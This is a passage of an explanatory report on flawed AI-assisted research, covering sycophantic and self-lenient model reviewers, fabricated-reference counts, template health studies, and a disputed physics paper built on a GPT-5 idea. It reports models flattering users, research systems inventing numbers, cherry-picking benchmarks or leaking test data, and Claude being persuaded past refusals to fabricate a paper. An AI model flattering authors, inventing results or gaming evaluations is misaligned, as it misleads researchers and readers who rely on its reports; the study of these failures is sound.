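Automation bias means trusting a machine's output too much, either by preferring it to one's own judgement or by no longer checking it. It often begins sensibly, as when a programmer who has watched a model write forty correct functions skims the forty-first. But a model's mistakes usually look just like its correct answers, so the programmer gets no warning to slow down. The TMLR authors who could not answer basic questions about their own papers may have stopped checking in this way, or they may never have cared whether the papers were right.

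Many authors ask a model to check their work, but models tend to adjust their answers to what the user seems to want, a tendency called sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's choices between answers, and people may well prefer answers that agree with them. A user who types "is this right?" under a proof they plainly hope to submit is hinting that they want to hear "yes".

Models can be lenient reviewers even when the author isn't the one asking for the review. Verma describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 anonymized manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions, but four of the models accepted nearly all of the manuscripts, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds.

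A harder problem is that a model that makes a mistake because of a false belief will often use the same belief to judge the result. *Verification Mirage* (2026) isolated this effect with questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session and without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each model's errors were, the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds ratios, a model that accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept roughly 37% to 68% of its own.

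*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar gap in older models, which often failed to correct errors in their own output but could correct the same errors when they came from outside. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that checked and revised their answers over several rounds flagged more of the wrong answers but also more of the correct ones, and on average their revisions introduced more wrong answers than they fixed.

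A common remedy is to have the model review its work in a new chat, which at least removes the earlier conversation. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Song scored the reviews on a scale that rewards finding errors and penalizes false alarms. Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the original session and 28.6% in a new one, and the difference was not significant.

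Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Different models can also make the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

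Training can reduce these weaknesses. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after training for that purpose. Authors can also avoid much of the problem with current models by asking for a specific test. For example, they can ask a model to run the code on a case with a known answer, or to compare the training photographs with the test photographs. The results don't depend on the model's opinion of its own work.

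### Errors that read like good work

Careless papers used to contain visible slips, such as a wrong sign, a mislabelled axis or a table that didn't add up, and reviewers who noticed them knew to look harder. A model can remove most of these slips in one pass, and the errors that remain are harder to see.

In the image-classifier paper discussed earlier, the theorem might define a classifier as stable if small changes to the training photographs barely affect its *average* error, while the experiments treat it as stable if *individual* predictions barely change. The proof could then be correct and still not explain the results. The accuracy test might leave out photographs the classifier was unsure about, and so measure performance only on easy cases. The claim that earlier methods fail on small datasets might cite a real paper about small datasets that measured only speed.

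A faulty sentence can look fine on its own. To find the fault, a reviewer may have to compare two definitions several pages apart, look at the code, or read another paper. A fabricated reference is easier to catch, because a database search is enough to expose it. Specialists may even disagree about whether a test measures what its author thinks it does, as in the dispute over a criterion proposed in an AI-assisted *Physics Letters B* paper.

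In *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper*, Turner (2026) persuaded Claude Opus 4.6, after a few refusals, to fabricate a genomics paper that was absurd but looked legitimate. The paper claimed to work out how proteins fold from measurements of gene activity in single cells. Those measurements show roughly how much of a protein a cell is making, not how the protein folds. The paper had a theorem, professional-looking figures and 35 references to real publications, none of which was relevant to the point it was cited for. For example, it claimed that "concurrent studies" had confirmed 23 of its predicted drug targets, but cited three older papers that weren't about drug targets.

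Turner thinks noticing this would take expertise in both deep learning and single-cell genomics. That may overstate how hard the fake was to catch, since anyone could have seen that the results had no error bars or found that the link to the code was dead. Turner didn't send it to human reviewers, so we don't know how many it would have fooled.

A new Claude session, asked for a detailed conference review, rated the paper 2 out of 10 and identified the false biological premise, the invalid proof and the irrelevant citations. This conflicts less with the experiments on self-checking than it seems to, because Claude had written the falsehoods on request, so there need not have been any misunderstanding for the new session to repeat. But if a model misunderstands a definition while helping an author write a paper, a new session may well misunderstand it in the same way.

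### Editors still catch many of these papers

The best evidence against the idea that polish fools everyone comes from *Organization Science*. For *More Versus Better*, its AI task force scored the abstracts of 6,957 submissions with Pangram, the detector that NeurIPS used, and compared the scores with the editors' decisions. The table covers submissions made after ChatGPT's release:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Readability (standard deviations from average) | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
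|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | +0.04 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | −0.33 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | −0.61 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | −1.27 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Heavily AI-written abstracts had longer words, more jargon and more verbs turned into nouns. They also hedged less and gave more specific details, such as numbers. Together, these traits may explain why such abstracts can sound authoritative and still be tiring to read. Light use of AI did no visible harm.

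Among equally readable abstracts, papers whose abstracts were fully AI-written were desk-rejected about 19 percentage points more often than those with no AI writing, after adjustment for the editor, the date and whether all the authors worked in non-English-speaking countries. This suggests the editors were reacting to more than the prose. The task force thinks they mostly didn't recognize the text as AI-generated and judged the papers to be weak. Teams based entirely in non-English-speaking countries, who might have hoped to gain most from a model's English, had much higher desk-rejection rates than others, and using AI did not narrow the gap.

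The comparison doesn't separate the effects of AI from differences between heavy users and other authors. When the task force compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer significant, although less readable papers still did worse. Perhaps authors who rely heavily on AI would have submitted weak papers anyway. The 3.2% may also rise. Of the 144 heavily AI-written papers sent to reviewers, the journal rejected 83 and invited revisions of 15. It probably hadn't yet decided on the other 46.

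The task force also did not test whether the claims in these papers were true. An editor can reject a paper for a thin argument or an unclear contribution without finding an error, so we can infer little from these rejections about how editors would judge a well-argued paper with one wrong definition.

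## Which unsound AI-assisted papers have been approved, and what followed?

Journals and conferences have approved some AI-assisted papers with fabricated references or misleading methods, though editors turn away many weak ones. Fabricated references are easier to count. Misleading methods can do more damage, but finding them usually requires looking at the data or the code, so there are fewer counts of them, based on much smaller samples.

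### Counting fabricated references

The best-known count comes from *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues. They checked 4,841 of the conference's 5,290 accepted papers and listed 100 fabricated references in 53 of them, or 1.1%. At least three reviewers had read each paper. The team works for GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking references. The software searches the web and academic databases for each reference, and an employee then checks by hand whatever it flags.

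In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 references by type. Sixty-six were entirely invented, 27 mixed real details with false ones, and four had a working identifier that led to a different paper. Two contained placeholder text, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname", and one had a plausible title that matched no real work. Most of the affected papers had only one or two of these references.

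GPTZero has a commercial interest in alarming results, and The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* points out that the company used the analysis to promote its product. But GPTZero published the whole list, so anyone can check the references. Some of the errors are less serious than "fabricated" suggests. One reference cites a real paper but gives the wrong conference and year, omits two authors and adds another. Somebody could have read that paper and then let a model garble the entry.

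Researchers without a product to sell have found similar or higher rates. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They confirmed fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Their software flagged 2,950 papers, but nine in ten were false alarms, often because the software had misread a reference. They probably missed some fabricated references, because they checked only those that mentioned arXiv or an ACL conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

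GPTZero scanned 300 of about 20,000 ICLR 2026 submissions while they were still under review. Fifty had at least one obvious fabrication, and most of their reviewers had missed it, according to BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations*. That rate, one in six, is probably too high for the conference as a whole. The ICLR chairs desk-rejected only 779 of 19,525 submissions (4%) for violations of all kinds, including fabricated references, and authors withdrew another 5,042. For the one-in-six rate to hold, about half of the withdrawn papers would also need to have had fabricated references, unless the chairs missed many.

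Biomedicine has lower rates of fabricated references but far more papers. Researchers at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to about 57 per 10,000 in early 2026.

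Those rates count fabricated references, and some papers have several. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The automated check had a precision of 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it labelled as fabricated may have been real.

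| Papers checked | Share with a fabricated reference | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2024 (7,236 papers) | 0.28% | Sakai and colleagues |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025 (10,606 papers) | 2.59% | Sakai and colleagues |
| EMNLP 2025 alone (4,167 papers) | 3.7% | Sakai and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted (4,841 papers) | 1.1% | Shmatko and colleagues |
| ICLR 2026, under review (300 papers) | 17% | BetaKit |
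| PubMed Central, 2023 | 0.04% | CIDRAP |
| PubMed Central, early 2026 | 0.36% | CIDRAP |

These rows aren't strictly comparable. The Columbia team counted a reference only if its title matched no publication, whereas the conference counts include some references to real papers that get the details badly wrong.

The true number in biomedicine may be much higher. Zhao, Wang and colleagues looked up the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026). Some real references don't match any database entry, so the team used the unmatched share from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on the social science server SSRN. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 fabricated references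 in 2025.

The PubMed Central figure is roughly 20 times the rate per reference that the Columbia team found in late 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two studies, notes that the Columbia team verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number. That probably explains part of the gap. A model that invents a paper may not invent a number to go with it, so the Columbia count is best treated as a minimum. But Zhao's method doesn't identify individual fabrications, so anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the PubMed Central figure.

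Peer review removes few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there.

### What a fabricated reference proves

Authors who cite a paper that doesn't exist can't have opened it first. They skipped a check that takes about a minute, so they are less likely to have done longer ones. Even one false reference in fifty is therefore a good reason for an editor to ask to see the data.

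A fabricated citation doesn't prove that a paper's result is wrong. The theorem in the image-classifier paper would still hold if the paper's survey of earlier work cited a paper that doesn't exist. The NeurIPS board made this argument to Fortune, saying that the content of the affected papers is "not necessarily invalidated", since an author may have described a real paper to a model and asked it only to format the reference (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). That explanation fits the 27 partly correct references better than the 66 that were completely made up.

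A fabricated reference doesn't prove that AI wrote the paper, either. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors copy references from Google Scholar and reference managers, which can also contain fabricated entries. Ansari traces one of the NeurIPS fabrications to an earlier preprint and suggests that a model learned it from there. It seems more likely that the authors reused their own reference list, because the preprint and the NeurIPS paper are both called NFL-BA and look like versions of the same project.

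A fabricated reference matters more when a paper's conclusions depend on it. In a machine-learning paper it is often one of several citations for a remark that nobody disputes, whereas the references in a review article are its evidence. The Columbia team found that the fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. In one 2025 paper on a surgical technique for diverting urine, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were false. All 18 fitted the narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

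A reference list with no invented entries is weak evidence that anyone checked the paper. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from two AI search tools that retrieve papers from a database before citing them, and found none that were fabricated. As more authors use such tools, invented references may become rarer without any more authors reading what they cite. Zhao and colleagues think that citing real papers for claims they don't make is already a more common problem than inventing references, and looking up titles doesn't catch it.

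### What happened to the papers

Apart from arXiv, whose one-year ban is stricter, computer science conferences have responded the most firmly. During final checks on accepted papers, the 2026 ACL conference found more than 100 that cited non-existent work, according to ACL (2026). An automated system flagged the references and senior organizers confirmed them. The chairs rejected the papers, even though reviewers had recommended them and some authors had already made travel plans. The authors must now go through the normal resubmission process.

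Medical publishers have been slower to act. At the time of the Columbia audit, they had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on 98.4% of the affected papers. Many of these papers were only months old, so that figure may fall. The works that publishers have acted on often had seriously flawed reference lists. Tay describes a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted after it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and a journal article that it retracted because 12 of the 14 references reportedly did not exist.

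The difference partly reflects timing. A conference that checks papers before publication can decline to publish them. A journal that finds a fabricated reference in a published paper has to contact the authors, decide whether the conclusions depend on the reference, and write a public notice. A correction would be enough for a single false reference in an otherwise sound trial report.

### Studies produced from a template

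A paper can cite only real sources and report its calculations correctly, yet use a method that can't support its conclusion. Many recent studies of public health data probably have this fault. For example, anyone can download data from NHANES, a US survey that records people's diets, blood tests and illnesses. An author can then pick one factor and one illness, run a standard analysis and report that the two are associated. Richardson and Spick (2025), in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*, argue that open data, ready-made analysis software and generative AI have together removed most of what used to slow this work down.

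Each of these papers may look sound by itself. Suppose a survey covers 200 factors and 50 illnesses, which makes 10,000 possible pairs. If no factor were related to any illness, testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 500 associations. An author could write a paper about each one without making an arithmetic error. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold, such as 0.05 divided by the number of tests. But a reviewer who receives one paper with one test can't see the other 9,999, especially if different people ran them. Even an association that isn't due to chance may have a cause the paper doesn't mention, such as smoking or poverty.

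*Flood of AI-assisted research 'weakening quality of science'* (Times Higher Education, May 2025) reported that University of Surrey researchers had warned about NHANES papers. A later analysis, summarized by GRADE Working Group (2026), identified nine health datasets as likely targets of this kind of exploitation. In 2025, researchers published 23,005 papers on these datasets, about 11,577 more than earlier trends predicted. Although the excess was about half the total, that doesn't mean half of the papers were unsound, because some of the extra papers may be good and some of the predicted ones were surely poor.

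The evidence that AI produced them is indirect. Among papers based on CDC WONDER, a US government health database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. This suggests that many authors followed a template, which they could have done without AI. *Paper mill or paper mine?*, which looks at the surge in papers based on the Global Burden of Disease database, warns that it is hard to tell commercial paper mills from individuals who independently found the same shortcut.

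To catch these problems, a reviewer has to ask why the author chose this factor, this illness and these years of data, and whether the association holds after accounting for other likely causes. An editor can also search for near-identical papers on the same dataset, which is much quicker. Checking references wouldn't reveal the problems, and neither would re-running the code, since the code may do exactly what the paper describes.

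### Experiments that fail or go wrong

A paper is worse still if its numbers don't come from the experiment it describes. In the best-known test of an automated system for this fault, Beel and colleagues (2025) evaluated the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI that proposes ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. Coding errors caused five of the twelve proposed experiments to fail. The other seven led to manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. The system also presented established techniques as new, and some manuscripts had unfinished sections or missing figures.

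Only three of the twelve ideas led to a manuscript without false numbers. Twelve is a small sample, and Beel's team was testing a system rather than counting published papers, so we can't infer how often such manuscripts get through review. A reviewer would probably have noticed a missing figure, but a wrong accuracy value in a complete table is much harder to notice because the reviewer would have to compare it with the experiment's output.

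Models have become far better at writing code since then, so fewer experiments probably crash. But when an experiment crashes, the author at least knows it failed. Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 audit in which Luo and colleagues found subtler faults in two research systems. The systems could choose favorable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, use a misleading measure of success, or run several analyses and report the best. In all these cases the code runs, and the paper can accurately report the number the code produced.

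Luo's team also measured how well an auditor could detect such faults. With the manuscript alone, the auditor judged 53.7% of cases correctly, which is barely better than guessing if half the cases were faulty. With the code, logs and intermediate files as well, accuracy rose to 81.5%. The team constructed these cases for the test, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary submissions, but the size of the gap suggests that reviewers need to see more than the paper.

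Another 2026 test, SciIntegrity-Bench, put systems in situations designed to tempt them into dishonest research, and 34.2% of 231 runs either failed or produced flawed output. This lower rate is not evidence of improvement over Beel's four in seven, because the tasks were different and deliberately difficult.

### AI-written papers that reviewers accepted

Several companies and research groups have submitted AI-written papers to see whether they would pass peer review. In 2025, the AI Scientist's developers sent three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, with the organizers' permission. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* reports that the workshop accepted one. The developers then withdrew all three. They say the system wrote the accepted paper without human involvement, but people gave it a general topic and chose which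 papers to submit.

The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. At that rate, three papers of ordinary quality would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³, assuming independent decisions), and the expected number of acceptances would have been about two. Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, called its papers "okay but not great". Their problems included fabricated references, duplicated figures and a lack of methodological rigour.

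The AI Scientist's speed and low cost were more impressive. It took up to 15 hours and about $140 to produce a passable paper, while an information scientist quoted in the article thinks a graduate student might need a semester. Even if only one such paper in three is acceptable, each acceptance requires about $420 and up to 45 hours of computer time, though reviewers have to read all three papers.

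The company Intology said that a paper by its AI system Zochi had passed peer review for the main ACL 2025 conference, which is stronger evidence than acceptance at a workshop. People verified the results before submission and communicated with the reviewers. That makes the paper more trustworthy, but it means the acceptance doesn't show what the system could have done alone. The Autoscience Institute has said that ICLR workshops accepted papers by its system before they accepted the AI Scientist's.

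All three groups reported successes with systems they had built themselves. To calculate an acceptance rate, we would need to know how many papers each group generated, discarded and submitted. Even then, we would not know how many of the accepted papers were correct. Reviewers at the ICLR workshop judged one manuscript good enough to discuss there, but that does not show that its experiment would give the same result if someone else ran it.

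### How an unsound paper spreads

A fabricated reference can become harder to detect once a paper containing it is online. Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. An author who searches for a fabricated title may find an entry and assume the paper exists. Models trained on the published text can also learn the false reference. Zhao and colleagues treated a title as real if several papers cited it, so they would have missed the most widely copied fabrications.

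The Columbia team reports that some of the fabricated references it examined already appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. Columbia Nursing gives no example of a treatment that changed as a result. A fabricated reference has no data, so it can be cited for a false claim in a review, but it can't be included in the review's calculations unless someone also invents data for it.

A trial with false results can. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one estimate and gives more precise trials more weight. If trial *i* reports an effect *xᵢ* with standard error *sᵢ* (a measure of its uncertainty), the simplest method calculates

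combined effect = Σ(*xᵢ*/*sᵢ*²) / Σ(1/*sᵢ*²), with standard error 1/√Σ(1/*sᵢ*²).

Four sound trials of a drug might each find that it lowers blood pressure by 1 point, with a standard error of 1.5. Their combined effect would be 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the drug may do nothing. Adding a fifth trial with the same standard error and a false result of 5 points would raise the combined effect to 1.8 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.1. That interval excludes zero, so the one bad trial makes the drug appear to work. A careful reviewer would notice that the fifth trial disagreed with the rest, but wouldn't if the false result were 3 points and the other trials varied more.

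This mechanism applies equally to AI-assisted trials, because it doesn't depend on who or what produced the false number. However, most of the faulty AI-assisted papers on record aren't trials. Template studies of health surveys are the most likely to cause similar problems, because they report effects that a meta-analysis can include. They also often use the same participants. If a meta-analysis treated five papers about the same people as independent, its standard error would shrink by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, without any new evidence.

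In machine learning, a false result is more likely to spread when other researchers adopt the method or compare their own with it. A team building on the image-classifier paper might find within days that the accuracy gain disappears on new photographs. The team may then try something else without reporting the problem, so the published claim stays uncorrected and the next team repeats the work.

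## How did a disputed physics criterion pass its author, several AI models and a journal?

Claims in theoretical physics can rarely be tested as quickly as an image classifier can be tried on new photographs. In late 2025, *Physics Letters B* published a paper by Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University who has published for more than 30 years. The paper's main idea came from GPT-5, an OpenAI model. Several specialists think its main equation tests for something other than what Hsu wanted to know. Their complaint does not involve fabricated references or false data.

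### Can quantum mechanics be nonlinear?

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by its state, from which physicists calculate the probability of each measurement result. An operator called the Hamiltonian determines how the state changes over time. In the standard theory the Hamiltonian doesn't depend on the state. This makes the theory linear, which means that the sum of any two solutions of its main equation is also a solution.

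Most equations in physics are linear only approximately, so physicists have asked whether the Schrödinger equation is too. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg proposed adding terms to the Hamiltonian that contain averages calculated from the quantum state. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski soon showed that such terms would let people send signals faster than light, which relativity doesn't allow. Their argument relies on entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated however far apart they are. In standard quantum mechanics nobody can use those correlations to send a message.

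Some physicists have kept looking for a nonlinear theory that avoids this problem. In 2022 Kaplan and Rajendran published a model in which the extra term at each point depends only on averages from places and times from which light could have reached that point. In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Hsu (2025) looks for a general test of which state-dependent theories are compatible with relativity.

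### How GPT-5 came to propose the test

Hsu hadn't planned to write a paper with AI. In a podcast episode about the project, he describes asking models about his old papers to see how well they understood them. One, from 2014, argued that nonlinear terms would instantly entangle distant objects. GPT-5 summarized it correctly and offered to redo the analysis in the Tomonaga–Schwinger formulation of quantum field theory, a version physicists now seldom use. GPT-5 stated the conclusion before doing any of the derivation, writing that the new analysis would show why a nonlinear theory "cannot remain foliation independent without collapsing back to linear dynamics". Hsu accepted the offer, and within seconds GPT-5 had derived the equation the new paper is based on.

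A foliation is a way of slicing spacetime into successive moments. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so they slice spacetime differently, and a theory that respects relativity must give them all the same predictions. The check for this uses two points on one slice, *x* and *y*, that no light signal can connect. Pushing the slice slightly forward at *x* and then at *y* should give the same final state as doing it in the opposite order.

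For a standard theory, this requires the Hamiltonian's contributions at the two points to commute, meaning that their order makes no difference: [*H*(*x*), *H*(*y*)] = 0, where [*A*, *B*] stands for *AB* − *BA*. GPT-5 worked out what happens if the Hamiltonian also has a state-dependent term *N*. The condition becomes

[*H*(*x*), *N*(*y*)] + [*N*(*x*), *H*(*y*)] + [*N*(*x*), *N*(*y*)] + *iħ*(δ*ᵧN*(*x*) − δ*ₓN*(*y*)) = 0.

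Here δ*ᵧN*(*x*) is the change in the extra term at *x* when the slice moves forward at *y*, and *ħ* is a constant of nature.

### One model generates, others verify

Hsu checked the equation himself and also used a procedure he calls generate-and-verify, in which one model produces work and a second model, or a fresh session of the same one, looks for mistakes in it. The verifier's short prompt described it as a world-class theoretical physicist and instructed it to review each equation and reasoning step and to identify and summarize all problems. The output then went back for correction and another review.

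The main models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, with DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 added for the final rounds, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*. Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind research tool, also reviewed the finished work and agreed with the results. Hsu argues in his companion article, *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, that separate generators and verifiers are more reliable than a single answer from one model.

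Hsu treats agreement among the models as a fairly strong sign that a result is right, though not a guarantee, and continuing disagreement as a stronger sign that it's wrong. This approach helped at least once, when a model suggested extending the analysis with theorems from axiomatic quantum field theory, which is outside Hsu's specialty. The verifiers never agreed on whether this was a good idea. After studying the subject, Hsu concluded that it wasn't, because a nonlinear theory would probably violate the axioms behind those theorems.

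The journal's referee asked Hsu to apply the new condition to the Kaplan–Rajendran model. GPT-5 did the calculation, while Gemini and Qwen-Max at first got it wrong. After several more rounds, both models accepted GPT-5's answer, which Hsu also checked. The referee's request was useful, but it presupposed that the condition was valid. Hsu mentions no other requests, so we can't tell whether the referee also questioned the condition itself.

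### Oppenheim's objection

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, first discussed the paper in a blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). He wrote that he had no reason to believe it was wrong, but he thought it was unnecessary because Gisin and Polchinski had answered its question 35 years earlier. After a closer look, he updated the post on 7 December to say he now thought the proposed test had nothing to do with nonlinearity.

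A Hamiltonian is local if it is a sum of contributions that each involve only one point in space, and nonlocal if it directly combines quantities at different points. Hsu's paper applied the test to three nonlinear Hamiltonians, which Oppenheim (2025) compares with linear ones in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*. In the table, *O* and *P* are measurable quantities, and ⟨*O*⟩ is the average value of *O* in the current state.

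| Form of the term | Linear? | Local? | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *O*(*x*) | yes | yes | passes |
| *O*(*y*)*P*(*x*) | yes | no | fails |
| ⟨*O*(*x*)⟩*O*(*x*), Weinberg's type | no | yes | passes, if operators at distant points commute |
| ⟨*O*(*y*)⟩*P*(*x*) | no | no | fails |
| ⟨*O*(*y*)⟩*P*(*x*) with *y* in the past of *x*, the Kaplan–Rajendran type | no | no | fails |

The test passes every local Hamiltonian and fails every nonlocal one, whether linear or nonlinear. It therefore passes Weinberg's nonlinear Hamiltonians, even though Gisin and Polchinski had shown that this kind of theory allows faster-than-light signals.

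Oppenheim uses two entangled particles to explain what the test leaves out. Alice has one and Bob, far away, has the other. If both measure spin along the vertical axis, they always get opposite results, but each is equally likely to get "up" (+1) or "down" (−1). Suppose Bob's Hamiltonian contains the term λ⟨*Z*⟩*Z*, where *Z* is his particle's vertical spin, ⟨*Z*⟩ is its expected value and λ sets the term's strength. Before anyone measures, ⟨*Z*⟩ is 0, so the term vanishes. If Alice measures her particle and gets "up", Bob's is certain to be "down", so ⟨*Z*⟩ becomes −1 and her measurement instantly changes the term in Bob's Hamiltonian to −λ*Z*.

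Alice can't choose her result, and Bob wouldn't notice this change, but she can send him a signal by tilting her measurement axis by 45 degrees. Bob's spin then points one way or the opposite way along the tilted axis, depending on her result. The extra term turns the spin around the vertical, clockwise in one case and anticlockwise in the other, so after a quarter turn both possible spins lean towards the same side. If Bob now measures spin in that sideways direction, he gets one particular result about 85% of the time, compared with 50% if Alice had done nothing. With a large supply of entangled pairs, Bob could tell almost immediately whether Alice had measured hers, however far away she was.

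Hsu's condition can't detect this because it compares two orders of smooth evolution and includes no measurements. Even if all the algebra is right, a theory that allows Alice's signal can still pass the test.

### What Hsu concedes and what he doesn't

Hsu's paper cites Gisin and Polchinski and acknowledges that Weinberg's local term passes if operators at distant points commute, a property called microcausality. But Hsu argues that in a nonlinear theory microcausality "need not hold" later even if it holds at the start, because the mathematical transformation that carries a state forward in time depends on the state. In a linear theory, a single transformation applies to every state and preserves microcausality.

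That argument shows at most that microcausality might fail, but the paper makes stronger claims elsewhere. Its conclusion states that nonlinear evolution does not preserve these relations, and its abstract states that nonlinear modifications lead to violations of the condition. Hsu is more careful in the podcast, where he calls microcausality "questionable" in such theories and the condition necessary but not sufficient. A reader with no background in field theory could have noticed the change from "need not" to "does not", but could not have judged whether something else in the paper justified it.

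"Necessary but not sufficient" is a reasonable defence of the equation, because a test that rejects some bad theories can be useful even if it passes others. It's a weaker defence of the broad conclusion that nonlinear theories fail the test, which holds only if local nonlinear theories fail too.

In a comment under Oppenheim's post, Hsu agreed that the older results suggest it is very hard to make quantum mechanics nonlinear in a satisfactory way. But he thought the question deserved a closer look using field theory, since physicists still propose such models. He pointed out that the Kaplan–Rajendran model fails his condition, and suggested the condition might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. He rejects the charge that AI misled him into writing a bad paper.

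Someone who read only the journal paper wouldn't know that GPT-5 had supplied its main idea. The acknowledgement says that Hsu used models "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work", checked everything and takes full responsibility. Hsu disclosed GPT-5's role in the companion article and elsewhere in public.

### What other physicists think

The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri, who discussed the case in *AI's First Physics Paper*, would have been impressed if a graduate student had come up with the central idea. He agrees with Oppenheim that the test responds to nonlocality and thinks Hsu's argument about microcausality is inconclusive and possibly wrong. But he sees some value in the test. Two parts of the condition can fail. If the operators are nonlocal, the commutators don't vanish, and physicists already had reasons to distrust such theories. If only the averages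 come from elsewhere, as in the Kaplan–Rajendran model, the commutators vanish but the δ terms don't. The test might therefore expose a problem in that model that isn't otherwise obvious.

Kajuri also raises a more basic problem, which is that the equation GPT-5 started from may not be well defined. In 1998 Torre and Varadarajan showed that evolving a quantum field between arbitrary slices generally doesn't work in the usual mathematical framework when spacetime has more than two dimensions. Hsu replied that their result concerns large changes of slice, while his condition concerns very small ones. Kajuri doesn't know whether some version of the test can be saved.

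The most direct challenge came from Lajos Diósi, a Hungarian physicist who has worked on nonlinear quantum theories since the 1980s. His *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026) argues that local nonlinear theories satisfy Hsu's condition, so observers who slice spacetime differently still agree, even though the theories allow signals faster than light. He also explains that Hsu's 2014 result doesn't help because its nonlinear term was nonlocal from the start. If the nonlinear term for each of two distant objects contains only that object's own average, the objects evolve separately and never become entangled.

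In September 2026 Diósi returned to microcausality in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*. The proof is short. Once we fix the starting state, the averages in the Hamiltonian are ordinary functions of time. The evolution from that state is therefore an ordinary unitary transformation *U*, the kind that standard quantum mechanics uses. If *A* and *B* commute at the start, then later

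[*U*†*AU*, *U*†*BU*] = *U*†[*A*, *B*]*U* = 0,

where *U*† reverses *U*. The transformation does differ from one starting state to another, as Hsu wrote, but each one preserves microcausality. This covers theories whose nonlinearity enters through averages, including the local Weinberg type, and it leaves out measurements.

That seems to settle the main point against Hsu, but the critics still disagree about what the failure means. Oppenheim holds that the signals make Weinberg's theory violate relativity, whereas Diósi distinguishes a theory that allows such signals from one whose equations depend on the choice of slices. The status of the Kaplan–Rajendran model is also unresolved. Oppenheim thinks the Gisin–Polchinski argument applies to it, but according to Kajuri, the model's designers also give up the idea that a measurement collapses the state, which the argument requires.

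Hsu was right that the wider question is still open. Adrian Kent proposed in 2005 that the state at each place should reflect only measurement results that a light signal could have carried there. Bob's average would then stay at 0 until a light signal from Alice's measurement could reach him. Physicists are still developing that approach, for example in *A Causal Schrödinger-Newton Theory that Conserves Energy and Momentum* (2026).

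### Why nobody stopped it

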